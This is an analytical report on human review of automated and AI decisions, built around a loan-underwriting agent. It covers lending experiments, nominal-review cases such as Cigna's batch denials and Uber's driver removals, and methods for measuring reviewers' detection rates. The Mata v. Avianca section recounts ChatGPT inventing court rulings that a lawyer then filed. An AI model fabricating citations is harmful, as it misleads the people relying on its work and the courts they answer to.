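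The published version of *Rise of the Machines* adds that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but software did better on risky and complex ones. This weakens the case for escalating hard cases to people. However, the complex loans were ones where default was hard to predict, such as loans to borrowers with little credit history. An underwriter who predicts these defaults poorly may still be good at understanding an unusual payslip.

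Underwriters never saw the software's decisions, so the experiment didn't test human review. People who do worse than a machine on their own might still catch some of its mistakes.

### Suppliers who could adjust the model

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes an experiment, begun in 2018, that gave suppliers more freedom to depart from a model's recommendations. The researchers worked with Credit2B, which assesses business customers for suppliers that sell on credit. Its model recommends a credit limit for each customer. The researchers randomly gave about half of 428 suppliers a slider to raise or lower this limit using their own knowledge.

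The gap between the model's limits and actual lending grew 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Over the next two months, late payments in their portfolios fell 13% more. The improvement was concentrated among private companies without social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private companies with them.

Suppliers did better where they probably had information that wasn't in the model's data, often from dealing with the customer. In one comment on file, a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been generous with its terms from the start. An underwriter who reads the same three payslips as the agent has no such advantage, but she could gain one by phoning the applicant.

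Late payments got worse under the slider among customers that several suppliers were competing for. This may have been deliberate, since suppliers with the slider also had a much larger increase in orders. A supplier may accept some late payment in return for sales, while the model measures only the risk.

Costello and colleagues had only two months of results, and some suppliers were free to depart from the model before the experiment began. The results are also old. In 2018, the model already did as well as suppliers on customers with a social media presence, and current systems can process far more information, so there are probably fewer customers about whom a supplier has more information than the software.

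### A lender that brought back loan officers

A more recent study, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), uses records from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, the company's AI decided every application alone. A regulatory cap on interest rates then made it harder to charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and the AI rejected so many applicants that the company's growth suffered. The company hired loan officers to review every AI recommendation and make the final decisions.

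An officer reads the AI's report, meets the applicant online for about half an hour, and decides whether to lend and on what terms. The officers approved 28,137 loans in 2024. The AI had advised refusing 61% of the roughly 18,500 that the researchers could analyze. On average, the officers lent 27% more than the AI recommended, at 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and for about 25 months instead of 17.

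Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have been on the AI's terms. The officers did better on 52% of the loans, but a few expensive mistakes lowered their average profit. Overall, their profit was lower than the estimate by about 0.5% of the loan amount.

This average doesn't show whether the officers were right to override the AI's refusals. The AI had advised against making those loans, but the researchers estimated the profit as if the company had lent on the AI's suggested terms. The data also exclude everyone the officers refused.

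The study is more useful for showing when officers did well. The table gives differences in percentage points of the loan amount. A positive figure means officers added more to profit, relative to the AI, on loans with the listed circumstance than on loans without it.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help | 8% | +0.86 |
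| Officer wrote long notes | 27% | +0.52 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.39 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | 5% | −1.05 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | 55% | −0.70 |
| Officer had little experience of the borrower's industry | 22% | −0.68 |
| Officer approved the loan in the last working hour on Friday | 3% | −0.63 |
| Officer approved the loan in the half hour before dinner | 8% | −0.37 |

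These are correlations, so other differences between the loans could explain some of them. But the positive results fit the experiment with suppliers, since an officer learns about a family's support by talking to the borrower. Several of the negative results involve working conditions that a company can change. For example, this company displayed approvals in real time on a large screen in the officers' meeting room, which put pressure on anyone who had fallen behind.

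In July 2024, the company began to evaluate officers on how many loans they approved and how many defaulted, with equal weight on each. Afterward, losses on loans to people from an officer's hometown and on loans approved late on Friday were no longer detectable. But losses at busy times of day and before dinner became detectable only after the change. Chen and colleagues think the new policy demanded more mental effort. A lender that rewards its underwriters for accuracy may therefore also need to give them smaller queues.

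### What an override rate hides

The 61% figure is the share of approved loans that the AI had advised refusing, not the override rate, which also depends on how many of the AI's refusals the officers upheld. For example, officers who approved 6,100 loans against the AI's advice would have overridden half of its refusals if it had recommended 12,200, but only a tenth if it had recommended 61,000.

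Even an accurate override rate is a poor measure of the quality of review. Suppose two teams of underwriters each receive 5,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and each team changes 100, an override rate of 2%. The first team corrects 60 errors and spoils 40 correct recommendations, which reduces the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 80. The second corrects 5 and spoils 95, which raises the number to 190.

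A low override rate is just as ambiguous, since it can come from an accurate agent or an inattentive reviewer. If the rate falls over several months, engineers may have fixed the agent's mistakes, or underwriters may have stopped opening the payslips. A supervisor couldn't solve this by requiring a minimum rate, because underwriters could meet it by changing recommendations at random.

In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan evaluators made better decisions when they could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that these evaluators did not disagree with the algorithm much more often than those who could not see the factors, but their disagreements were more often right because they could notice when the factors seemed to contradict each other. They rejected fewer qualified applicants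 without approving significantly more risky ones. A manager who tracked only how often evaluators overrode the algorithm would have missed most of this improvement.

Lu also found that too much disagreement made decisions worse. The interview gives no effect sizes, so a lender can't use it to estimate the value of a similar display. The lender could test such a display by having a second underwriter decide a random sample of files without seeing the agent's recommendation or the first underwriter's decision. The sample should include files that the first underwriter approved unchanged, since those contain the errors she missed.

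### Advice from a banker and an AI

A person's involvement can also affect how customers behave, whether or not it makes the output more accurate. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested this at a large German savings bank that was considering a new product, investments in personal loans.

In one study, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, once alone and once after seeing an AI's estimate of the risk. Their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases and were about three percentage points less accurate than the AI's alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The bankers had only the same seven facts about each loan as the AI and could not talk to the borrower.

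In October and November 2021, the researchers invited customers at two branches to invest in ten loans. Customers had €100 available for each loan and a chance that one decision would be paid out in real money. The 130 customers in the analysis decided first without advice and then with it. The researchers told one group that the advice came from an AI and another that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group received the joint advice but was told only about the banker.

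For four of the loans, the AI's advice and the joint advice were identical. Customers followed it 79% of the time when they knew that a banker had worked with the AI, and 68% when they believed it came from the AI alone. They followed advice from "a banker" about as often as joint advice. Another online experiment suggested that a person's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice but did not make them expect it to be better.

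The customers benefited from following the advice more often, partly because seven of the ten recommendations were right. They might also have followed bad advice more readily. The experiment therefore measured how persuasive human involvement is, not whether it corrects errors. It gives some support to Ben Green's concern that a human reviewer can make a flawed system look legitimate. An applicant might similarly be less willing to challenge a refusal signed by an underwriter, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

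### What firms and their staff report

Much of the other evidence on how review works in practice comes from people describing their own work. For its case study *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) interviewed people involved in German lending. The study describes a common arrangement in which a bank's system gives each application a traffic-light rating. Green means approval and red means refusal. Yellow means the result is unclear, so a risk analyst reviews the case and decides.

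Employees who meet customers usually have no authority to change a clear result, but they can sometimes arrange an exception. One adviser recalled assuming that two customers on parental leave could not get a mortgage, until a colleague told him to process their application manually. Their case resembles that of the applicant who took unpaid leave, but here a person helped.

Someone has to ask for such an exception. If the lender used a traffic-light system and sent analysts only the yellow cases, with debt ratios from 38% to 42%, the applicant's incorrect ratio of 44% would be red. The error would keep her file from the analysts, even if they knew how to treat unpaid leave.

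HIIG also found that most of these systems apply fixed rules and that newer AI was not yet common in credit checks. Some employees did not know which type of system their bank used. Nobody had a complete overview of the process, which made it harder to correct special cases. HIIG concludes that human expertise is indispensable, but it bases this on interviews, partly with people whose expertise is in question. The Chinese lender's officers could probably have described good exceptions too, but their records show a small average loss.

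The Bank of England's surveys, in which financial firms reported few fully autonomous uses of AI, are also self-reports. A lender could truthfully report that its AI is not fully autonomous even if its underwriter approves the AI's refusals after ten seconds.

The ICO looked into automated decisions with more than 30 employers for its recruitment research. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations On The Use Of Automated Decision-making* (2026), the ICO found that employers often relied solely on automated tools without effective human oversight and did not consistently give candidates a way to challenge decisions. Many also failed to explain the tools to candidates, or to assess the privacy risks properly before using them.

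The ICO's findings are about hiring, and the ICO presumably relied partly on what employers told it. The summary gives no rates, so readers can't infer how many banks have the same problem. The findings are still a reason to check a firm's description of human oversight against its logs.

### Cost and capacity

Human review can cost more than using the language model behind an agent. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an executive at the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer service agent. Tokens, the units of text that firms pay for when they use a language model, made up 20% to 25%.

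The article doesn't describe how many answers people checked or how carefully, and it warns that the figures will differ for other work. A high share of spending also doesn't prove that oversight is expensive. If oversight costs 73 cents of every dollar and tokens cost 22 cents, halving the price of tokens raises oversight's share to 82%, even though the reviewers' work and pay are unchanged.

Review's share of the cost per file can also make poor review look efficient. If an underwriter costs the lender $50 an hour and the agent uses 50 cents of tokens per file, a six-minute review costs $5, or 91% of the total. A half-minute review costs about 42 cents, or 45%. On 5,000 files a month, the lender would save almost $23,000, but the cost report would not show that the underwriter had stopped checking the payslips.

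Some organizations run short of reviewers before they change their rules about review. The best record of this comes from software, where developers propose code changes in pull requests and a colleague normally reviews each one before it takes effect. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer.

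The company reached the goal in the tenth month, and by the end it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. These findings come from the company's logs, so they don't depend on what reviewers remember or admit. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, though, so other companies may change more slowly.

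Developers elsewhere describe similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the load of reviewing code can cause fatigue and lead to shallow or skipped reviews, although developers also said that AI reviewers improved quality and speed. It mentions that StrongDM has deliberately abandoned human review and instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

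Although human review had weakened, He and colleagues found that developers reversed or repaired changes at about the same rates as before. The comments that reviewers stopped writing may have prevented few serious faults, or automated reviewers may have caught those faults instead. Some faults may also have been too recent for anyone to have found them.

A lender should be cautious about being reassured by a similar record. Faulty software often stops working or annoys its users, so someone eventually reports it. An applicant whose refusal letter cites insufficient income may never learn that the agent included a month of unpaid leave when it averaged her income, so she has little reason to complain. The number of refusals the lender reopens could stay flat no matter how many refusals were wrong.

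## Cases in which review was absent or nominal

Some bad refusals become public because a journalist obtains internal documents, the people affected sue, or a regulator investigates. These cases can reveal details that surveys leave out, such as what a reviewer saw before approving a decision. They also mix findings with untested accusations. Two of the main cases come from outside finance, one from health insurance and one from ride-hailing.

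### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that the US health insurer Cigna used to review claims. Cigna kept a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. If the list didn't match the billed test to the patient's diagnosis, the software marked the claim for denial. Many US states require a doctor at the insurer to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds, so a Cigna doctor, called a medical director, signed each denial.

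According to former employees, Cigna's medical directors signed claim denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 took ten seconds. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that speed, the doctors spent about 100 hours in total on the 300,000 denials. At six minutes per claim, the time a proper income check takes in the lending example, they would have spent 30,000 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had worked full time on nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds per claim, the same time the hurried underwriter spent on the refusal letter.

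One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed his records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor's letter also referred to the records, so access to them was not enough to prevent the mistake.

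Cost helps explain why Cigna wanted the system. Former executives said an ordinary denial, with checks by a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If each of those denials had needed a $200 review, Cigna would have lost more than $1 million a year.

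Requiring a doctor's review had protected patients partly by making denials expensive, and signing denials in batches removed that protection. Loan applicants never had that protection, because a lender would not grant an $8,000 loan to save $5 of an underwriter's time.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to pay for routine screenings faster, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that patients had received their care before the review.

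### The lawsuit against Cigna

Cigna customers sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in which each side summarized its case, Cigna disputed the figure of 1.2 seconds. It said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could approve a denial if they agreed the service was unnecessary. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

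Cigna's description of the review does not mention patient records. If the description is complete, the doctors were comparing a diagnosis code with a policy, much as the software had already done. A doctor who repeats the software's check can catch a malfunction, but not a case where the policy doesn't suit the patient.

In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California partly rejected Cigna's request to dismiss the case (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and considers whether they would amount to a violation of the law. The plaintiffs said their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system.

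The judge held that the plans' wording does not allow an algorithm to make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also requires a licensed physician or other competent health professional to make such denials. The judge wrote that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, as the plaintiffs alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm. He was interpreting insurance plans and a health care law, so his ruling doesn't bind lenders, but the same objection could be raised against the ten-second loan refusal.

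The plaintiffs lost on other points. The judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified specific plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer had stated that the company sends a particular letter after every PxDx denial, and that no such letters existed for those three. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of the system but had no evidence.

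Other patients face the same difficulty. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that some insurers have denied that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims, and that proving otherwise can be hard. The insurer usually holds the only records of how it made a decision.

In August 2026, the case was still in discovery, the stage at which the two sides exchange evidence. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). They asked the court to set October 29 as the deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent other customers. The court had earlier scheduled a trial for November 2027 and had not yet decided whether Cigna's doctors reviewed claims in the way the plaintiffs allege.

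### Drivers removed by Uber

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the quality of human review. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after accusing them of fraud. The drivers could no longer work through Uber and lost significant income (WageIndicator, *April 2023*), and Uber described its decisions as final (BDK Advokati, *Uber judgment*). The drivers argued that software had made these decisions without meaningful human involvement, which would bring the decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

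Uber replied that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to Personnel Today. It told the courts that two members of its risk team had to agree before it removed a driver. As described, this rule resembles the two signatures that many payment departments require for a transfer.

A lower court accepted Uber's account in 2021, but the Court of Appeal overturned that decision. It found that the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to the law chambers Fountain Court. Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications or level of knowledge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated.

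These reasons concern what the reviewers knew and did, not how fast they worked. The two courts appear to have disagreed about whether Uber's description of its procedure was enough. It satisfied the lower court, but the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the people involved could judge a case and had done so. A lender with a well-written review policy but no records of what its underwriters looked at would do well in the lower court but badly in the Court of Appeal.

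The lack of contact with drivers matters because a sign of fraud can have an innocent explanation, and a second reviewer adds little if both reviewers see the same incomplete evidence. For example, software might flag an account that appears in two cities within an hour. Two reviewers could look at the same map, agree that this was impossible and close the account, when a phone call might have revealed that the driver had left his old phone with his brother in the other city.

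According to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on work, the Court of Appeal also ordered Uber to explain its automated decisions and held that trade secrets did not justify withholding information relevant to an explanation. In October 2023, the District Court of Amsterdam found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. The ruling concerned two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by the drivers' union ADCU. The court penalised Uber for failing to explain its decisions, not for weak review.

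In a newer collective claim against Uber, the foundation WIE International alleges that the company's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention, according to a summary from Rechtspraak, the website of the Dutch courts. The 2023 ruling concerned different decisions and doesn't settle these allegations.

### Earnest's loan refusals

Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending, including that it failed to reduce the risk that AI underwriting models would harm non-white and non-citizen consumers (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

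*Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) reports that Earnest had used a three-stage algorithmic process with "knockout rules" since 2014. One rule allegedly refused applicants automatically because of their immigration status, according to *Massachusetts attorney general settles with student lender for $2.5M* (Orrick, 2025). The attorney general also objected to a model's use of the cohort default rate, which measures how often a college's former students default on their loans. Applicants could therefore lose points because others from their college had defaulted.

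A reviewer who only checked whether Earnest had followed its own rules would not have helped these applicants, because she would have approved the refusal of anyone with the immigration status named in the rule. She would also have struggled to see from single files how the college's default rate affected different racial groups, as with the seasonal workers in the lending example.

Earnest also used human judgment, which the attorney general criticized. Orrick quotes an allegation of "arbitrary human-based loan assessments". According to Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, the attorney general alleged that both manual underwriting and the AI models contributed to the harm. A lender that told its underwriters to override the agent whenever they saw fit could face the same accusation. Underwriters need standards for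 granting exceptions, and someone has to check which applicants receive them.

Earnest settled through an assurance of discontinuance in place of a court order, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). The company has to develop and maintain a detailed governance structure. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

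### Credit card refusals in Hamburg

The Hamburg data protection authority announced in September 2025 that it had fined an unnamed financial company €492,000. The company had used automated decisions to refuse credit cards to several customers with good credit, and it did not adequately explain the refusals when the customers asked why. The authority took the company's cooperation into account when it set the fine.

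The GDPR allows fully automated refusals under certain conditions, but the company violated it by failing to explain the refusal. Without an explanation, a customer with good credit couldn't tell whether the company had used the wrong address, confused her with someone else or applied a rule she could have challenged.

This case was simpler than Uber's because no person had reviewed the refusals. Nominal review can delay enforcement as well as fail to catch errors. If an employee had signed each refusal after ten seconds, the authority would have had to show that her review was nominal before it could enforce the duties that apply to automated decisions.

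### A signature on a language model's work

None of these four cases appears to involve an AI agent. The Cigna system matched codes against a list, and the attorney general's case against Earnest was about scoring models and fixed rules. A New York court case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), is closer to the lending agent because a person signed false text from a language model.

In a lawsuit against an airline, a lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court rulings. His colleague signed the filing without reading the rulings it cited. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

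The lawyer who signed the filing had the authority to change it and the training to check it, and he could have looked up a ruling in minutes. Instead, he relied on his colleague, who had relied on ChatGPT. The underwriter in the running example is in a similar position, because she could open the payslips with one click but doesn't. In the court case, however, the opposing side had a strong reason to check every citation. Nobody has that role when a lender refuses a loan, and the applicant may not see the calculation.

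### How review became nominal

| Case | What reviewers saw | Time per decision | Main weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Codes and a coverage policy, according to Cigna; no patient records, according to former employees | 1.2 seconds on average, which Cigna disputes | Volume and missing information | Allegations in a continuing lawsuit |
| Uber | Evidence of suspected fraud, without speaking to the driver | Not established | No proof of expertise or real assessment | Finding by an appeal court |
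| Earnest | Nothing, where the knockout rule applied | None, where the knockout rule applied | A harmful rule and arbitrary human judgment | Allegations that ended in a settlement |
| Hamburg | No reviewer | None | No reviewer and no adequate explanation | Finding by a regulator |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | The filing, with the means to look up its citations | Not established | Failure to check | Finding by a court |

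Excessive review volume is easy to detect but easy to mistake for a simple shortage of reviewers. If Cigna had hired enough doctors to spend six minutes on each claim but shown them only the codes, they would have had little to review after the first few seconds. A lender should therefore make sure its underwriters can see the payslips and the policy on unpaid leave before it pays for more of their time.

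None of the cases clearly involves reviewers who lacked the formal authority to disagree. Cigna's account implies that its doctors could decline to approve a denial. At Uber, either of the two reviewers could supposedly have blocked a removal. An organization chart or a list of permissions would not have shown the problem with either system.

Productivity targets can discourage reviewers from disagreeing even when they are allowed to. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard that showed how many PxDx cases each had handled. ProPublica does not report that Cigna punished doctors for rejecting proposed denials, but the scorecard alone may have discouraged them from doing so. A doctor who spent six minutes on each claim would finish ten an hour, while one who spent 1.2 seconds would finish 3,000. The slower doctor would look extremely unproductive on the scorecard, even if she was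 the only one who found mistakes.

### How often review fails

Case reports cannot show how often review fails. Even the Cigna documents, which cover more than 300,000 denials, don't show how many were wrong. The executive who helped create PxDx said it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. About 300 patients lost money they were owed if 99.9% of the denials were right, and 15,000 did if 95% were. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't tell whether the denial is right, and no one can work out the error rate from the review time alone.

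Appeals would not settle the question, because Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, and those who did were probably not typical. Van Terheyden, for example, is a physician who persisted after his first appeal failed, while someone without medical training might have paid the $350.

Successful reviews rarely become public either. If an underwriter notices the month of unpaid leave and approves the loan, the applicant has no reason to call a lawyer or a journalist, and she probably never learns that the agent recommended refusal.

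## How much review catches how much error

A lender can estimate how well its own review works without waiting for a lawsuit or a news report. It needs the agent's error rate (p), the reviewers' detection rate (d) and their false override rate (f). The share of decisions that are still wrong after review is then:

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

The errors that remain after review are the agent's errors that reviewers miss plus the errors reviewers add by changing correct outputs.

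The lender in the running example handles 10,000 applications in two months. If the agent gets 3% of them wrong, it makes 300 errors. If reviewers catch 40% of those errors and wrongly change 1% of the agent's correct outputs, they remove 120 errors and add 97. That leaves 277 wrong decisions, only 23 fewer than without review. These rates, like the rates and costs in the other worked examples, are assumptions rather than measurements.

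If engineers cut the agent's error rate to 0.5%, the same reviewers add more errors than they remove. The agent now makes 50 errors. The reviewers miss 30 of them and add about 100 new ones, which leaves about 130 wrong decisions, compared with 50 without review.

Review reduces errors only when pd is greater than (1 − p)f. These reviewers meet that condition only if the agent gets more than about 2.4% of cases wrong. The lending agent in the running example gets 2% wrong, which is slightly too few for their review to help. To reduce the errors of an agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time, they would have to wrongly change fewer than about one in 500 correct outputs.

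### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

The formula treats all errors alike, but they harm different people. A wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant, while a wrongful approval mostly costs the lender money but can also leave the borrower with a debt she can't repay.

Suppose the agent recommends 4,000 refusals, 200 of them wrong, and 6,000 approvals, 100 of them wrong. If reviewers have the same detection and false override rates for refusals and approvals, the number of errors they correct and introduce depends on which files the lender has them read.

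| Files reviewed | Hours at six minutes a file | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| All | 1,000 | 179 | 98 | 277 |
| Refusals only | 400 | 120 | 138 | 258 |
| Approvals only | 600 | 259 | 60 | 319 |

Reviewing only the refusals leaves the fewest errors and takes the least time of the three kinds of review. Reviewing only the approvals leaves more errors than no review, because reviewers wrongly refuse 59 people and stop only 40 bad loans.

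The lender may still prefer to review approvals. Suppose a wrongful approval costs it $3,000, a wrongful refusal costs it $200 in lost profit, and an underwriter costs $50 an hour. Reviewing approvals then saves the lender about $78,000 compared with no review, while reviewing refusals costs it an extra $118,000. Reviewing refusals spares 80 applicants a wrongful refusal, so it reduces the combined losses of the lender and applicants only if a wrongful refusal costs each applicant more than about $1,475. Someone who needs a car to start a job could easily lose more than that, while someone who finds a slightly more expensive loan the next day would lose less.

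### Sending fewer cases to reviewers

Reading all 10,000 files takes 1,000 hours, which is more hours than three underwriters can work in two months. At $50 an hour, the lender pays about $2,200 for each of the 23 errors it removes.

Escalation could leave 192 wrong decisions instead of 277. If triggers send reviewers 20% of the files, and these 2,000 files contain 70% of the errors, reviewers will see 210 errors. If the detection rate also rises to 60%, because reviewers have fewer files to check and encounter errors more often, they will catch 126 of those errors and add about 18 new ones, in 200 hours.

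Those assumptions are generous, and the table shows what happens without them. The false override rate stays at 1% throughout.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every file, 40% detected | 120 | 97 | 277 |
| Triggers find 70% of errors, 60% detected | 126 | 18 | 192 |
| Triggers find 70% of errors, 40% detected | 84 | 18 | 234 |
| Triggers work no better than chance, 40% detected | 24 | 19 | 295 |
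| Triggers find 5% of errors, 40% detected | 6 | 20 | 314 |

The last row is possible if the triggers miss mistakes that look ordinary, such as copied debts, and mostly flag harmless files, such as those of people who just got a raise.

Even with good triggers, nobody reviews the 8,000 files they don't flag, which contain 90 errors. The lender can check its triggers by having someone review a random sample of 300 of those files, which takes 30 hours. It should expect to find about three errors if the triggers work as assumed, and about nine if they work no better than chance.

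If the lender doesn't set triggers for review, overworked reviewers will probably invent their own. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 experienced graders 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything, and all four groups concluded that this was impossible. They then discussed checking only some answers, such as those with full or zero marks, those where a few points would decide whether a student failed, or those where the AI was least confident. Some suggested starting with whichever answers were easiest or most fun to check.

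Most of these ideas are sensible, but a lender can't test a trigger that an underwriter hasn't written down. It also wouldn't know that one underwriter was looking for applicants close to refusal while her colleague was clearing the short files.

### What a clean sample can prove

Lenders will often want to estimate the agent's error rate from a sample. If the sample contains no errors, it is tempting to conclude that the agent makes almost none. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a more careful rule for samples larger than 30. If researchers detect no harmful events among n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. (*Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.)

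If an agent gets 1% of files wrong, the chance that 300 independent files are all correct is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 error-free files support the claim that the error rate is under 1%, but not a stronger claim. An agent just below that rate would still make almost 100 errors in 10,000 applications. To support a claim that the rate is under 0.1%, a lender would need 3,000 error-free files.

The files must also be independent and representative. If the 300 files come from only 30 employers and the agent treats applicants with the same kind of payslip alike, the sample may provide little more evidence than 30 independent files, which would support only the claim that the error rate is under 10%. Repeated runs of one application add even less evidence.

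A review that finds no errors overall is also weak evidence of accuracy for small groups. If six of the 300 applicants are seasonal workers, the agent could be wrong about 39% of all seasonal workers and still have a 5% chance of getting all six right.

The medical guide also covers how thoroughly researchers looked for harmful events, and the same concern applies to loan files. If the people who recheck the sample notice only half of the errors in it, 300 apparently clean files support an error rate under 2%, not under 1%.

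### Rare errors in luggage and mammograms

Detection rates are harder to estimate because reviewers may do worse when errors are rare. The best evidence comes from people who search X-ray images for weapons or tumors. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that people searching images became much less accurate when targets seldom appeared. In an artificial baggage search, people missed roughly four times as large a share of targets when targets were in 1% of images rather than half, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016).

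*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that training does not remove the problem. It also seems to get worse as targets become even rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs) analyzed millions of searches in an airport security smartphone game and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

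The most useful study for a lender is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), which took place in a working hospital. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 old mammograms with invented names, half of them showing a cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognizing an added mammogram as a test. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

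The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work, but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory, where half of the images showed cancer. Of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The laboratory readers also raised more false alarms, on 27% of the normal mammograms compared with 20%, but that difference could be chance.

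The laboratory session differed from normal work in other ways, and the readers knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because people should try harder when they think the patient is real. They acknowledge that a perfect comparison is impossible, since a clinic where half the patients had cancer would make everyone suspicious.

The size of the effect may not carry over to lending, because underwriters compare documents rather than search gray images for faint shadows, but the direction probably does. If a lender tests its underwriters for an afternoon on files of which half are wrong, it should expect them to catch a smaller share of errors in their normal work. The same reasoning supports the assumption that escalation raises the detection rate, because errors make up about 10% of the files that good triggers send to reviewers, compared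 with 3% of all files.

### Planting errors in the queue

Real threats are so rare at airports that screeners' ordinary work gives almost no evidence of whether they would notice one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the system shows whether she was right. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these images on average. At many airports, a screener whose detection rate falls below a set minimum must take more training and pass a test before going back to work.

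A lender could do the same, for example by seeding 100 wrong recommendations among 10,000 real ones over two months and counting how many the underwriters correct. Reading the 100 would take the underwriters about ten hours. The lender's software must block the resulting letters and keep the invented applicants out of its accounts. Evans and colleagues say it was challenging for the hospital to invent records and keep them out of official reports, but they think the method could become a routine quality check.

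The planted errors have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's test images. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system had put the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had put the threat in a bag. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws would score well without being good at finding weapons. Underwriters could likewise learn to recognize test applicants if their payslips all came from the same two years. The safest planted errors are probably errors the agent has actually made, with the names and dates changed.

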